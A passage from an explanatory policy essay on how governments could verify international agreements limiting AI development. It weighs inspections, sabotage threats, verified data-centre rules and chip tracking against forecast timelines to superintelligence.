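| Emergency inspections or threats of sabotage | 1 year | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| Verified rules for data centres | 5 years | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| Well-protected infrastructure and new defences | 10 years | 75% | 50% | 29% |

One to two decades is probably enough time to build a verification system if work begins now. If governments wait five years to start, the chance that they finish too late rises from 16 to 29 per cent with a median forecast of 20 years to superintelligence, and from 29 to 50 per cent with a median of ten years. Negotiations alone could cause such a delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but that the vast majority of methods need years of research first.

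A longer horizon helps some plans but weakens others. Threats of sabotage are most credible now, while laboratories are vulnerable and the largest data centres are easy to find. In ten years, states could have moved their most important work underground or spread it over many sites. The case for using a lead to work on safety also weakens, because a lead won't last two decades if competitors keep copying the leader's work. Resilience gains most from a long horizon, since factories, power grids and weapons take a long time to build.

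If AI matches top experts at virtually everything before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, none of the slower measures will be ready. Governments would have to rely on what they could set up within months, such as inspectors in the largest data centres, interviews with staff, and intelligence about chips and power use. Harack and colleagues think that checks by people could be arranged quickly but would be too unreliable to support a treaty on their own.

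Such a crude agreement could still be worth having, because it would delay superintelligence. The shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows down. If two governments stopped their largest training runs for a year, engineers would have that year to build better ways to check compliance, which could make a longer halt possible. The first year would be the riskiest, since each side would have to stop when it was least able to see what the other was doing.

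Neither government has agreed to anything like this in the 2026 talks, but states can do some of the groundwork without an agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend that states track AI chips and the machines that make them, and avoid building AI data centres next to secret military equipment. A country that puts the two side by side today may have to refuse inspectors later, even if it wants a treaty by then.
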